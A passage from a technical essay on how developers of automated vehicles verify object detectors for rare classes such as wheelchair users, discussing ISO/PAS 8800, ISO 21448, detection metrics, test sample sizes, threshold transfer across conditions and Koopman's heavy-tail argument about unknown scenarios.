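Detector A satisfies MLR1 but violates SR1, because it misses stop signs in 10% of frames and SR1 allows only 5%. This violation is not visible in the score. Average precision also summarises performance over all confidence thresholds, whereas the detector in the vehicle uses only one.

Hawkins recognises that a developer has to justify the threshold against all three safety requirements, and must understand how they combine in the score to do so. The example describes this step only for position, which the score measures by overlap between boxes in the image and SR3 measures in metres. The team is to show that a box with too little overlap also violates SR3. But safety depends on the converse, that every box with enough overlap lies within 1.2 m of the true position. The simplest solution would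 be to keep three separate limits for the detector and use the composite score only to compare candidate models.

An earlier project provides evidence that overlap can also mislead in the other direction. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) show two images in which their detector found a pedestrian but drew a box that overlapped too little with the correct one. Both count as false positives, although braking would have been right if the pedestrian had been in the vehicle's path. They also warn that the formula a team uses to select a model involves essential trade-offs, so the whole team has to agree on it.

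### Counting frames instead of signs

SR1 limits the share of frames in which the detector misses a stop sign, but the analysis started from the number of signs missed. Suppose a test includes 100 stop signs with the same number of frames each. If the detector detects 96 of the signs in every frame and the other 4 in none, it succeeds in 96% of frames and meets SR1. A vehicle that passes 50 stop signs in 1,000 miles would then miss two of them completely.

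The 4 signs may not be a random selection. They may be the ones with graffiti or the ones behind branches, which would make them a rare class that nobody has named.

Counting frames also gives less weight to fast approaches, where a late or missing detection is most dangerous. At ten frames per second, a vehicle travelling at 36 km/h records 80 frames over the last 80 m, while one at 72 km/h records only 40. A detector could completely fail to detect 9 signs out of 100 and still succeed in 95.3% of frames if the vehicle approached those 9 at 72 km/h and the other 91 at 36 km/h.

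Hawkins notes that the system's architect can specify how many detections the vehicle needs per sign to respond safely. A requirement could use that number, such as at least ten correct frames before the braking point for 99.9% of stop signs. Testers would then have to count approaches and would need many more different signs.

### Synthetic rain, glare and haze

The team had too few images with heavy rain, so it added synthetic ones. It used simple mathematical models for fog and generative AI for rain and glare, and people checked random samples of the AI's output. This kind of augmentation is optional under ISO/PAS 8800. ISO's August 2024 draft covers it in Annex G, which is informative (non-normative).

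Augmentation works well for weather, because a developer can add rain to an existing photograph without changing the sign. It helps much less with rare classes. If a team has 20 photographs of a toad sign and renders each in all 1,728 conditions, it gets 34,560 images of the same 20 views, with no new mountings, backgrounds or viewing angles for the detector to learn from.

A second risk arises when synthetic images appear in both training and verification data. The detector may learn to handle the generator's version of rain and pass the test without being able to handle real rain. Hawkins describes augmentation in both sets, and checking images by eye would not necessarily catch this problem. A developer could reduce the risk by using a different generator for each set and by comparing synthetic with real results for light rain, where real images exist. Borg and colleagues, who used only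 simulated images, found that simulation particularly limits the validity of negative examples, meaning objects that the detector should not mistake for a pedestrian.

People who had not worked on the development assembled a separate dataset for verification. They added images from the extremes of the listed ranges and combinations that experts considered difficult, such as an obscured sign in fog and low light. The team also increased the haze in images step by step until performance fell below the limit. The selected model maintained a mean average precision of 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5.

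This is better evidence than a score over all weather, because it shows the point at which the detector stops meeting its requirement. But it doesn't establish that the detector meets MLR2, which includes high fog. For that, the developer would also have to establish what visibility in metres corresponds to a haze level of 0.5, and whether "high" fog is thicker than that. Hawkins also sets the goal that the detector should be no worse than a competent human driver at spotting stop signs in fog, but reports no measurements of human drivers. If the detector falls short, the developer could restrict the vehicle to lighter fog, as the example mentions.

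### Why verification data need a different mix

The requirement for balance comes from a document older than ISO/PAS 8800, the University of York's *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021). It requires developers to state how balanced both the classes and the features are when they validate data. It notes that counting samples per class may be simple, but that rare combinations of features are harder to assess.

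Balancing the classes makes sense for training. If 99% of the images show common signs, training reduces total error mainly by improving performance on those signs, just as the team in the opening example gains more from common objects than from wheelchair users. Adding images of rare signs gives errors on those signs more weight in the total.

Hawkins says that verification data should not have the same balance, but does not spell out the reason. The main one is that balanced data misrepresent how often errors will occur on the road. Take a detector that exactly meets SR1 and has a false stop sign in 1% of the frames without a real one:

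| Test data | Frames with a stop sign | Correct detections | False detections | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced, 43 classes with 1,000 frames each | 1,000 | 950 | 420 | 69% |
| Road-like, 100,000 frames | 100 | 95 | 999 | 9% |

The detector is the same in both rows. On the road, where the example assumes one stop sign in 1,000 frames, false detections outnumber correct ones by more than ten to one. The rest of the system would have to filter out these false detections, and a developer who had only the balanced result would underestimate how much filtering is needed. Average precision also depends on the proportion of frames that contain a stop sign, so a detector that scores 0.90 on balanced data would not necessarily score 0.90 in traffic.

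A test set that copies the mix on the road would contain too few images of rare classes. Abbaspour and colleagues describe stratified sampling, which gives the training and test sets the same proportions of each label, so a class with ten images in the whole collection would have two in a 20% test set. Verification therefore needs both a road-like sample, for the overall error rates, and additional images of each rare class and difficult condition. Testers should report results for the two parts separately or weight them by how often each case occurs. An unweighted error rate for the pooled images wouldn't show how well the system performs either on the road or on the rare class.

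### SMIRK and its slices

SMIRK is an automatic emergency braking system for pedestrians that exists only in a simulator. Borg and colleagues published its code, data and complete safety case for others to reuse. The work predates ISO/PAS 8800 by more than two years and follows AMLAS and a draft of ISO 21448, but it is more explicit than the traffic-sign example about testing parts of the data.

The safety case limits missed pedestrians within 50 m to 7%. To limit misses that cluster in time, it also requires that in 99% of sequences of five consecutive images, the detector must not miss the same pedestrian within 80 m in more than one image. A detector that never detects 4% of pedestrians would meet the first requirement but probably fail the second. A detector could still meet the second requirement while never detecting a group of pedestrians that appears in fewer than 1% of sequences.

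The team tested the detector on the whole verification set and on eight slices, which it chose for technical or ethical reasons:

- pedestrians closer than 50 m, and those further away
- running pedestrians, and walking ones
- pedestrians partly outside the image
- men, women and children

Separate results for children are clearly better than a single score for all pedestrians. However, the numerical limits apply to pedestrians in general or within a certain distance, and none is specific to children. A developer could therefore report a poor result for children without violating a numerical requirement, although there is a general requirement to detect pedestrians regardless of appearance.

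The slices also contain little variety in human figures. The simulator offered eight, and the team used each in only one dataset. Each figure went through 616 scenarios with different speeds, angles and distances. The verification set had three figures: a woman in business clothes, a boy and a male road worker. The slice for women therefore contains only one woman, and the slice for children only one boy. A difference between the slices for men and women could come from the road worker's clothing as easily as from gender.

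Separating the figures made the test harder, since the training data contained two men and one woman but no child or road worker. This split tests how the detector handles unfamiliar people more fairly than a random split would, but it left the training data without classes that the team knew to be in the ODD. A production team would want children in both the training and test sets, but not the same children.

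Borg and colleagues traced their safety requirements to their data requirements in a matrix, much as Clause 11 now requires. They marked the requirement on sequences of five images as unrelated to the data. This is questionable, because a detector is likely to miss the same person several times in a row if the training data contain nobody similar.

The tests did lead to one restriction by distance, on SMIRK's second model, which rejects images unlike its training data to prevent braking for objects such as cones. This model's results for objects closer than 10 m were so unreliable that the team switched it off in that range. The team still considers its evidence sufficient for SMIRK's narrow ODD, which consists of rural roads in clear daylight with at most one pedestrian. The ODD covers only upright pedestrians, so SMIRK has no requirement to detect a wheelchair user.

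### Images selected for triggering conditions

Developers can extend a verification set with PeSOTIF, a public collection of 1,126 images from road tests, accident videos, experiments and existing datasets. The collection is based on a list of triggering conditions. One part covers rain, snow, airborne particles and difficult lighting. The other covers animals, landslips, falling objects and road users with an unusual appearance or posture, such as overturned cars and people lying on the ground.

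Experienced drivers labelled the images in PeSOTIF and marked 2,555 objects as hard to recognise in their context, compared with 2,778 ordinary ones. This lets testers score the hard objects separately, which most driving datasets do not allow. One detector achieved a mean average precision of 0.66 on a large general test set but only 0.46 on PeSOTIF. A combination of five such detectors scored 0.44 on the images with difficult weather or light and 0.60 on those with unusual objects.

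This does not show that unusual objects are the smaller problem. The labels cover eleven classes, including cars, people and traffic cones but no animals or landslips, so overlooking a deer in one of these images does not change a detector's score.

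## Testing whether the target holds in each class and condition

A developer who has collected enough images of wheelchair users still has to show that the detector meets its target for them, both by day and at dusk. ISO 21448 covers this work in Clause 10, on known scenarios, and ISO/PAS 8800 covers it in Clause 12, on verification and validation of the AI system.

### What the two clauses require

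Hodge and colleagues say that verification under ISO 21448 concentrates on area 2, the known hazardous scenarios. It includes boundary tests, which find the point where a system goes from failing to safe. The traffic-sign team ran one by increasing the haze until performance fell below the limit.

Clause 10 has separate headings for sensing, planning, actuation and the integrated system, and ends with an evaluation of the residual risk from known hazardous scenarios. The introduction to ISO (2022) gives examples of suitable methods, including simulation, test tracks and long-term driving. Hoss and colleagues found that the provisional 2019 version listed points to consider when verifying perception but left the design of the tests open. That version also suggested performance metrics that do not account for safety.

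Annex C (informative) of the 2022 edition gives an example of a statistical argument. According to *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (Patel and Jung, 2026), the example assumes one environment and does not establish what holds in another. A developer could follow it using only data from dry summer days, which would not show whether the target holds in November rain.

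Hawkins lists the requirements of Clause 12 of ISO/PAS 8800. Developers must test the integrated AI system and every component that can be tested separately. Each component test case needs a pass/fail criterion, and the test cases must "adequately verify" the AI safety requirements within the specified input space. Validation must then confirm that the AI safety requirements still hold once the AI system is part of the larger system.

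The clause therefore covers seated figures at dusk if the developer has included them in the input space. It does not specify how many test cases are adequate.

Developers must also derive test cases using an appropriate combination of methods from ISO 26262. One method is to form equivalence classes, which Abbaspour and colleagues describe as groups of inputs that should trigger similar responses, so that a few tests can represent each group. This works for conventional code because an engineer can read the code to see which inputs follow the same path. With a learned detector, nobody knows in advance which inputs will produce similar responses. The detector in the opening example misses most wheelchair users, even though they belong to the class "pedestrian". Guessing errors from experience, another of the listed methods, suits rare objects better, and the triggering conditions from Clause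 7 of ISO 21448 are an obvious source of guesses.

Hodge and colleagues write that ISO/PAS 8800 also mandates synthetic edge cases. Hawkins lists no such requirement, so this probably overstates the specification.

### Reporting where a requirement holds

The most useful requirement for rare classes is that developers must identify where the AI system does not fully conform to its requirements, or fulfils them in only part of the input space, and report this to the team responsible for the larger system. Hawkins lists this requirement with the derivation of AI safety requirements, outside Clause 12. A separate work product records the known insufficiencies and the parts of the input space they affect.

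Suppose the target is to miss at most 1.3% of wheelchair users, and the detector misses 0.5% by day and 4% at dusk. The developer reports that the detector fails the target at dusk, and the vehicle team can lower the vehicle's speed then or rely more on the lidar.

But the duty depends on how the developer words the requirement. If a fifth of encounters happen at dusk, the average miss rate is 0.8 × 0.5% + 0.2 × 4% = 1.2%. This meets a requirement that limits only the average, and the developer could argue that it has nothing to report. If the requirement is worded "by day and at dusk, each", the same test results violate it.

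### What counts as a detection

Testers need a rule for identifying misses before they can count them. In *Checklist to Transparently Define Test Oracles for TP, FP, and FN Objects*, Hoss (2023) calls the mechanism that applies such rules a test oracle and lists 15 aspects of it that testers should disclose. The oracle compares the detector's objects with a reference list, often made by human labellers, and matches the pairs that are close enough.

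Public benchmarks differ in how closely a detected box must match the labelled one. In nuScenes, a collection of drives recorded in cities, the centres of the two boxes may be up to 2 m apart. KITTI, an older collection from Germany, uses overlap, which is the area or volume the two boxes share divided by the total they cover together. Hoss and colleagues give 50% as an example of the minimum overlap, and Patel and Jung give 70% for cars.

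The choice of matching rule affects small objects most. Suppose a detector gets the size of every box right but places it 0.5 m too far away. For a car 4.5 m long, the overlap is 4.0 ÷ 5.0 = 80%. For a wheelchair user 1.2 m long, it is 0.7 ÷ 1.7 = 41%. With a 50% minimum overlap, every car counts as detected and every wheelchair user as missed, whereas all of them count as detected under the 2 m rule.

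Neither rule is right in general. An error of half a metre may not matter if the person is 40 m away, while under the 2 m rule a box on the pavement would count as detecting someone in the road.

Long objects cause the opposite problem. In one of Hoss's examples, the detector perceives only the rear of a truck. If the truck is 16 m long and the detected box covers the last 3 m, the centres are 6.5 m apart and the overlap is 19%. Both rules count this as a missed truck and a ghost object, although a vehicle behind the truck has all the information it needs to brake.

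Testers also decide which objects to leave out, and these exclusions can remove the cases that a triggering condition produces. The nuScenes reference list contains only objects with at least one lidar or radar point, so a dark carton that reflects nothing back to either sensor is left out of the test. Fog creates a similar gap when the labels come from the vehicle's own camera, because the labeller may miss the same person the system misses. Hoss advises using a better reference sensor if the test is meant to reveal the limits of the hardware.

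Other exclusions are harder to judge. A cyclist hidden behind a truck could count as a miss, but the planner may already be designed to allow for someone there. A pedestrian far from the road seems irrelevant unless they are running towards the junction. Testers may also ignore a single missed frame, which is reasonable at a high frame rate but less so at two frames per second, the rate used in nuScenes evaluation.

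Hoss concludes that nobody can define hits and misses completely objectively, because labelling involves judgement, and that counts of them support a safety case only if the rules are clear. Hoss also marks several details left unpublished from an earlier test by the same author. Even a perfect count would not be enough, because a vehicle can detect a person and still misjudge their speed.

Developers should set the scoring rules before they see any results. In the example with the misplaced boxes, lowering the minimum overlap from 50% to 40% would change the result for wheelchair users from total failure to a perfect score.

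### Moving a threshold to another condition

Patel and Jung tested whether a detector that meets a target in one condition still meets it in another. Their lidar detector consists of four separately trained neural networks and reports a car only if at least three of them detect it. Two indicators measure the uncertainty of each detection. One rises when the networks' estimates of the car's position and size differ more, and the other rises when their confidence scores for the car are lower. The system rejects every detection whose uncertainty exceeds a threshold.

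Their performance target limits the share of wrong detections among the accepted ones, calculated for each frame (one lidar point cloud) and then averaged over frames. They first selected a threshold that kept this share within the limit in one condition, allowing a 5% probability of error. Then they applied the same threshold to data from another condition and calculated a 95% confidence interval for the share of wrong detections there. The result falls into one of three categories:

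| Outcome | Where the interval lies | What the developer does next |
|---|---|---|
| Applicable | At or below the limit | Use the threshold, if enough cars still reach the planner |
| Not applicable | Above the limit | Select a new threshold, restrict the ODD or add a measure elsewhere in the vehicle |
| Not determined | On both sides of the limit | Record more data and treat the condition as unverified |

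If even the strictest candidate fails in the first condition, there is no threshold to transfer.

One study compared near cars with far cars, clear weather with rain, and KITTI with nuScenes. The limits, fixed in advance, were 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%, with 5% and 10% added for exploration. No threshold passed at 0.1% or 0.01%, because there was too little data.

The study's main result depends on what counts as one independent observation. When each frame counted as one, 168 of 240 comparisons gave a decision, either applicable or not applicable. Only 5 did when each whole recording counted as one, and all 5 were "applicable" outcomes on nuScenes at the lenient 10% limit.

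Counting whole recordings is sounder because frames from the same recording are so similar. A nuScenes recording lasts about 20 seconds and has a labelled frame every half second, so its 40 or so labelled frames show largely the same cars from nearly the same position. Patel and Jung report that ISO/PAS 8800 lists nearly identical frames in training and test data as a lack of independence. Counted by recording, their data do not show whether any transferred threshold meets the 1% limit.

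The results by frame are therefore only suggestive. At the 10% limit, thresholds set at near distance tended to fail at far distance, and thresholds set in clear weather tended to fail in rain. Thresholds transferred from far to near distance, or from rain to clear weather, held in all five random splits of the data. At the 1% limit, only a transfer from nuScenes to KITTI failed in every split, and no transfer between clear weather and rain failed in any.

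Patel and Jung also checked whether a common summary score would have revealed the failures. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) measures how well an indicator separates correct from wrong detections, with 0.5 for chance and 1 for perfect separation. These are four of the transfers that failed:

| Transfer | AUROC | Wrong detections before any rejection |
|---|---|---|
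| Near to far, KITTI | 0.915 → 0.845 | 34% → 76% |
| Near to far, nuScenes | 0.729 → 0.655 | 19% → 51% |
| Clear to rain, nuScenes | 0.844 → 0.856 | 33% → 42% |
| nuScenes to KITTI | 0.749 → 0.905 | 35% → 55% |

In the last two rows, the score improved even though the threshold no longer met the limit. In rain, the average share of accepted detections that were wrong rose from 9% to 17%. AUROC does not depend on how many wrong detections there are, so a team that checked only AUROC would have concluded that rain did no harm.

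The comparison does not prove that rain caused the failures. The rainy recordings also differ in location and traffic, and the label "rain" may only mean a wet road. The detector differs between the two datasets, as do the surroundings. Patel and Jung studied only cars, the class with the most labels in both datasets, and only one type of detector. But if two of the best-known public datasets have too few recordings to confirm a 1% limit for cars, they are very unlikely to support one for wheelchair users.

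### Passing a test by rejecting most detections

At the 1% limit, every transferred threshold with an applicable outcome rejected at least 71% of the correct detections. Thresholds selected in the same condition did little better, keeping a median of 33% of correct detections at best.

A threshold can pass in this way because a frame with no accepted detections counts as having no wrong ones. Written as a formula:

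average share of wrong detections = probability that a frame has an accepted detection × average share of wrong detections in such frames

If the system accepts a detection in only 0.8% of frames, the average error across all frames cannot exceed 0.8%, even if every accepted detection is wrong. A detector that never reports a car passes at any limit. One set of transfers from KITTI to nuScenes came close to this, keeping almost no correct detections.

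Even before any threshold was applied, the detections on nuScenes matched only 40% of the labelled cars. If a threshold then kept 29% of those, about 12% of the labelled cars would reach the planner. A production detector should do much better, since Patel and Jung trained their nuScenes networks for about half the usual time, but a stricter threshold would also remove some of its correct detections.

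They therefore recommend a second target, a minimum share of labelled cars that must reach the planner. This target matters more for wheelchair users, because the limit of 1 in 2,000 from the two-class calculation applies to misses. Thresholds against ghost objects may also affect rare classes most, since networks trained on few examples of wheelchair users will probably give conflicting outputs for them more often.

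A separate threshold for each condition would reduce the trade-off, but the vehicle would have to identify which condition it is in. It can get the distance to a car from the detected box, but it needs a separate signal for rain, and developers have to include that signal's errors in the calculation. A separate threshold for wheelchair users would be harder still, because the detector would have to recognise the wheelchair before it could apply the right threshold.

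### How many encounters a test needs

Patel and Jung give a lower bound on the number of independent observations:

n ≥ ln(error probability) ÷ ln(1 − limit)

The bound assumes the best possible test result, zero errors. If the true error rate is just above the limit, the probability of seeing no errors in n independent observations is about (1 − limit)ⁿ. The test needs enough observations to bring this probability below the accepted risk of a wrong conclusion.

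At a limit of 1% and an error probability of 5%, selecting a threshold takes at least 299 observations. Testing it takes at least 368 more, because Patel and Jung allow only half the error probability on each side of the interval. The nuScenes validation set has 150 recordings, of which 24 are in daylight rain.

The same formula applies to misses. To show that the target of at most 1 miss per 2,000 wheelchair users (5 × 10⁻⁴) holds, with an error probability of 5%, a developer needs about 6,000 encounters without a miss. At one encounter per 1,000 hours, that takes 6 million hours of driving. A fleet of 1,000 vehicles on the road for ten hours a day would take about 20 months.

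One miss raises the required number of encounters to about 9,500. A system therefore has to be much better than its target to have a good chance of passing. A system that misses 1 wheelchair user in 20,000 would still have about a 26% chance of at least one miss in 6,000 encounters.

The effort varies widely with the way the developer divided the risk between classes:

| Target | Encounters without a miss | Hours of ordinary driving |
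|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians, 1 in 2 million | 6 million | 6 million |
| Wheelchair users, 1 in 2,000 | 6,000 | 6 million |
| Wheelchair users, 1 in 200,000 | 600,000 | 600 million |
| Wheelchair users, 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 3 billion |

The targets in the first two rows require the same driving time because they allow the same harm per hour. But the rare class is easier to test with arranged encounters, because a developer can arrange the 6,000 needed with wheelchair users but not the 6 million needed with pedestrians. The fairer targets in the last two rows remove this advantage.

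Testing each sensor separately requires far fewer encounters, provided that the three sensors fail independently. The limit of 1.3% per sensor rests on that assumption, and 229 encounters without a miss are enough to test it. A dataset that meets the invented requirement of 500 wheelchair users at dusk could supply them, if the team kept at least 229 of those people out of training. Without evidence that the sensors fail independently, the developer needs about 6,000 encounters with the whole system.

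Each condition also needs its own encounters, and a developer who relies on several results at once has to divide the error probability among them. With eight conditions, the minimum at the 1.3% limit rises from 229 to 388 encounters for each, or about 3,100 in total. This increase is moderate because the minimum for each condition grows with the logarithm of the number of conditions. Tightening the limit raises the minimum far more, because the two are almost inversely proportional.

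### What can replace ordinary driving

Nearly all of the 6 million hours would include no wheelchair users, so a developer can avoid most of that driving by seeking them out. If vehicles recording near rehabilitation clinics met six wheelchair users an hour, 1,000 hours would be enough. Patel and Jung point out that deliberately over-recording a rare condition changes the average over all frames but supplies the observations that a separate test needs.

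Such recordings cannot show how often an ordinary trip leads to an encounter, and the target depends on that rate. They may also be unrepresentative, because traffic near a clinic is slow, many of the wheelchairs may be the same model, and the vehicles may record the same people repeatedly.

Staged tests can cover situations that are too dangerous or too rare to record, such as a wheelchair user crossing at dusk in front of a vehicle travelling at 60 km/h. Regulators already prescribe some tests with particular objects. Hoss and colleagues describe a United Nations regulation for automated lane keeping on motorways that requires tests with small targets, such as pedestrians, near the edges of the sensors' minimum field of view.

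Staged tests are limited by how few different people take part. Suppose 20 volunteers each cross 300 times, for 6,000 crossings without a miss. If the detector either always or never recognises a given person, these are only 20 independent observations, and they support an upper limit of about 14% on the share of people it misses. More crossings by the same volunteers would show how the detector performs at different speeds and in different light, but not with other people and wheelchairs.

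Simulation can generate any number of wheelchair users, but the results apply only to simulated ones. Hoss and colleagues consider real tests indispensable for perception because sensors interact with their surroundings in ways that are hard to reproduce. Radar reflections from motorway guardrails, for example, were still a research topic when they wrote. Simulation is more convincing for testing what follows a detection or a miss, such as whether the planner brakes in time after the detector has lost a person for half a second. ISO/PAS 8800 covers virtual and physical testing in a subclause of about a page.

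Developers can also replay recorded sensor data through each new version of the software, so an update does not require another 6,000 encounters on the road. According to Hoss and colleagues, an industry white paper recommends replay provided developers validate the replay system and keep test data separate from development data. Replay does not help if the sensors or their positions change.

Test data is difficult to keep separate from development data over several rounds of development. If engineers study the detector's misses on the test recordings and retrain it to avoid them, those recordings become development data, and a perfect result on them is weak evidence that the detector meets its target. Werling and colleagues find most of their statistical methods suitable for any component but call for extra care with machine learning because it can overfit in this way. A developer who expects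 several rounds should therefore hold back some of the recordings for a final test.

### One noise limit for every manoeuvre

An overall limit can also be too strict. Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026), in *When and How Severely*, tested a 10-billion-parameter driving model that plans the vehicle's path from camera images and produces a text explanation of its decision. They ran it on 1,996 recorded clips and repeated each clip with eight disturbances: four strengths of random image noise (10, 30, 50 and 70), two strengths of fog, and darker and brighter images.

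They defined the noise limit as the highest strength at which the average error of the planned path stayed within 15% of the error on clean images. Over all clips, the limit was 50. They also measured how far the path deviated when a disturbance changed the model's explanation, and sorted these cases into six bands. The last column shows the share in the two worst bands:

| Manoeuvre | Clips | Noise limit | Severe deviations |
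|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping the lane | 213 | 50 | 2.9% |
| Following a vehicle | 475 | 50 | 3.0% |
| Passing | 177 | 70 | 3.3% |
| Turning right | 40 | 70 | 6.8% |
| Stop signals | 302 | 70 | 11.8% |
| Intersections | 344 | 70 | 8.8% |
| Nudging to the right | 7 | 30 | 13.6% |

Four of the six manoeuvres with at least 30 clips tolerated the strongest noise in the test, so a general limit of 50 would restrict the vehicle unnecessarily during those four. Priyadershi and Frtunikj suggest that traffic lights and crossing vehicles stand out even in a noisy image, whereas following another vehicle requires continuous estimates of distance.

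The evidence for the gap is weaker than it looks in the table. When the clips were repeatedly resampled, stop signals reached a limit of 70 in only 56% of the samples and intersections in only 58%. On the clips with a named manoeuvre, the overall average at strength 70 exceeded its budget by just 5 mm (2.214 m against 2.209 m), so a slightly larger budget would have raised the overall limit to 70 as well. The opposite case, where the overall limit is too lenient, matters more for safety, but the evidence for it comes from seven clips.

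The 15% rule also allows a larger increase in error for manoeuvres that the model already performs badly. On clean images, the average error is 1.31 m for keeping the lane and 2.47 m at stop signals, so the rule allows an extra 0.20 m and 0.37 m respectively. This may explain part of the difference in noise limits.

The severity results are a better reason to look beyond the average. When the explanation changed, strong noise and brighter images caused similar average deviations (23.3 m and 21.0 m, on a measure that combines the whole path), but 7.5% of the cases with noise were severe, compared with 4.9% of those with brighter images. Priyadershi and Frtunikj had no collision data, so "severe" only means a large deviation from the path planned on clean images. Even so, stop signals have both a high noise limit and four times the share of severe deviations found in lane keeping. A developer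 who raised that limit because the average error was acceptable would be raising it for one of the manoeuvres where a wrong decision changes the path most.

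## Arguing about scenarios nobody listed, before and after release

Developers can test for a rare class, or set a target for it, only after somebody has named it. The earlier example of an unknown hazardous scenario was a wheelchair user hidden by a large umbrella. Nobody has named that class, so no test set contains it. The developer still has to argue before release that such scenarios add little enough risk, and keep checking that argument once the vehicles are on the road.

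### Clauses 11 to 13 of ISO 21448

The work products of Clause 11, "Evaluation of unknown scenarios", are validation results for unknown hazardous scenarios and an evaluation of the residual risk from them. According to Betschinske and colleagues, the results must demonstrate that this risk meets the acceptance criteria, and the recommended methods include exploring real traffic and testing a fleet over a long period. Developers shall choose tests that cover the scenarios the system is reasonably likely to encounter in its lifetime. It matters whether "the system" means one vehicle or the whole fleet, because a fleet of 100,000 cars will encounter a pedestrian in a dinosaur costume, which a single car may never do.

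*Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* interprets ISO 21448 as requiring explicit evaluation of known scenarios and statistics-based testing for unknown ones. It also warns that the standard's four areas of known and unknown scenarios represent numbers of scenarios, not risk. Halving area 3 may remove very little risk if the frequent or severe scenarios are still in it. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* counts 16 methods that the standard suggests for evaluating residual risk.

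Under Clause 12, the team reviews all the work products and must provide an argument that it has achieved SOTIF, which is the basis for the recommendation for release. Clause 13, on the operation phase, was not in the provisional 2019 version. It requires a process for monitoring vehicles in the field, including checking whether the estimate of residual risk made at release was accurate. *STEAM & MoSAFE* describes how newly discovered problems then go back into the earlier activities. For example, after a near miss with the umbrella, the team would add it to the triggering conditions under Clause 7, and the scenario would move from area 3 to area 2.

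None of these accounts mentions a separate estimate of residual risk for each object class. A developer could apparently satisfy Clause 11 with one figure for everything unknown.

### Numbers and reasons in ISO/PAS 8800

Clause 8 of ISO/PAS 8800 covers the assurance argument for the AI system, including the categories of evidence, the roles of quantitative targets and qualitative arguments, and the evaluation of the finished argument. The informative Annex B gives an example structure.

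Because some scenarios are unknown, a safety argument needs reasons as well as numbers. If the system has detected 6,000 wheelchair users in a row, the developer still has to explain why that record should apply to the people the vehicle will meet next year. For example, the developer could explain why the lidar would still register a solid object when an umbrella covers the wheelchair.

Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025), in *What's Really Different with AI?*, separate the uncertainty that comes from an open world from the uncertainty that comes from AI. Using a model by Burton and Herd, they divide the argument into three parts, and the umbrella could expose a gap in any of them:

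- **Input space and requirements:** nobody specified that people may be hidden by something they carry. A conventional program written without machine learning would have the same gap.
- **Datasets:** the specification mentions umbrellas, but the training images contain hardly any.
- **Model performance:** the images contain plenty of umbrellas, and the detector still fails.

Nolte and colleagues conclude in a position paper that developers can reduce the residual risk but never eliminate it, because some uncertainty about the open world always remains. Their paper helps to locate a problem but does not measure it. They also object that ISO/PAS 8800 requires traceability from vehicle-level safety to AI-specific safety without providing a specific method. This makes field incidents harder to use, because an incident report describes what the vehicle did, and somebody has to trace that back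 to a missing requirement, a missing image or a weak detector.

Clause 14 of ISO/PAS 8800 covers measures during operation, with headings that include periodic re-evaluation of the assurance argument, field data collection, evaluation of field risk and countermeasures. One subclause lists retraining, re-validation, re-approval and re-deployment, in that order. Retraining a detector on umbrellas, for example, can change how well it finds other objects, so testing it only on umbrellas would not be enough.

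### Driving without a failure

The most direct statistical argument comes from driving a long way and counting hazardous events. Unknown scenarios then turn up as often as they do in ordinary traffic, without anyone having to think of them first. One of ISO's example validation targets is an endurance run of a set number of hours without hazardous behaviour.

The example in Annex C.3 of ISO 21448 assumes that events follow a Poisson distribution, so they are independent and their expected number is proportional to the distance driven. A developer then needs to drive about three times the permitted average distance between events, without an event, to be 95% confident of meeting the permitted rate. Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, recommends testing for three to ten times that distance. If the permitted rate is one critical mishap per 100 million miles, this means up to a billion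 miles of testing, or about 25 round trips on every road in the world.

Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ways to shorten such tests and found that all had gaps or other substantial shortcomings, and that none could fully replace driving in real traffic. They also quote a draft of ISO/TS 5083, a specification for automated driving systems, which suggests about as much real-world test driving for Level 3 as for current Level 2 systems. If developers calculated the distance for higher levels as they do for Level 2, it would be infeasible to drive. The driving that companies can afford therefore supports only part of the argument for a driverless vehicle.

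The assumptions can also easily stop holding. A software update, a new city or the first snow can change the rate of events, and miles driven before the change may be poor evidence of the new rate.

Even a successful run measures only aggregate performance. Suppose a fleet drives 30 million hours without injuring anybody, and one in ten people the system misses would be injured. If the fleet meets one pedestrian an hour, the run supports an upper limit of about 1 missed pedestrian in a million. If it meets one wheelchair user every 1,000 hours, the run supports a much weaker limit of 1 missed wheelchair user in 1,000. If it meets a single pedestrian in a dinosaur costume, the run provides almost no evidence about how often the system misses people in costumes.

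### Koopman's heavy-tail argument

Most developers also fix what they find. If new problems then become rarer, they may take this as evidence that few remain. Koopman's slides challenge that inference with two invented vehicles, each of which has one unsafe "surprise" per million miles:

| | Few types | Many types |
|---|---|---|
| Types of surprise | 100 | 100,000 |
| Miles between surprises of the same type | 100 million | 100 billion |
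| Miles between surprises of any type | 1 million | 1 million |
| Types seen in 1 billion test miles | All, about ten times each | 1% |
| Miles between surprises after fixing every type seen | No surprises left, with luck | 1.01 million |

The last figure follows from the number of types that remain. A type that occurs once in 100 billion miles has a 99% chance (e^(−0.01)) of not appearing in a billion miles. The team finds and fixes about 1,000 types, but 99,000 remain, so the rate of surprises falls by only 1%. Halving that rate would take 69 billion miles.

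A developer can partly distinguish the two cases by counting repeats. If the team fixed nothing, about 900 of the 1,000 surprises in the first case would be repeats of a type already seen, compared with about 5 in the second. A high share of first-time surprises therefore suggests that many more types exist.

A mixture of common and rare types is harder to recognise. Suppose half of the surprises come from 50 common types and the other half from 50,000 rare ones. The rate has fallen by 48% after 300 million miles of finding and fixing, but by only 50% after a billion, so a team that sees the early fall may wrongly expect it to continue. A falling rate supports a claim about residual risk only if it approaches an acceptable level, and only for the roads and seasons the team covered.

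*Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing*, a summary of the position paper on this argument, concludes that a simple cycle of driving, failing and fixing may never make vehicles acceptably safe. Vehicles would also need to detect when they encounter something unexpected.

The argument depends on how surprises are distributed, and the slide that introduces the heavy tail has a question mark in its title. The argument is also about reducing surprises rather than measuring how often they occur. A few million miles are enough to show that either vehicle has about one surprise per million miles. If that rate were already acceptable, having 100 types of surprise or 100,000 would make no difference to the overall risk, although it could still matter a great deal to wheelchair users.

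### The restatement and the curse of rarity

*Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* (Koopman, 2026) raises two further difficulties, one of which is that an edge case may consist entirely of familiar things. If a pedestrian rests a hand on a fixed stop sign, the vehicle should stop, let the person cross and drive on. If a construction worker is holding the sign, the vehicle should wait until the worker turns it round. Any reasonable training set contains people, poles and stop signs, so a list of object classes would not reveal whether the vehicle can tell these situations apart.

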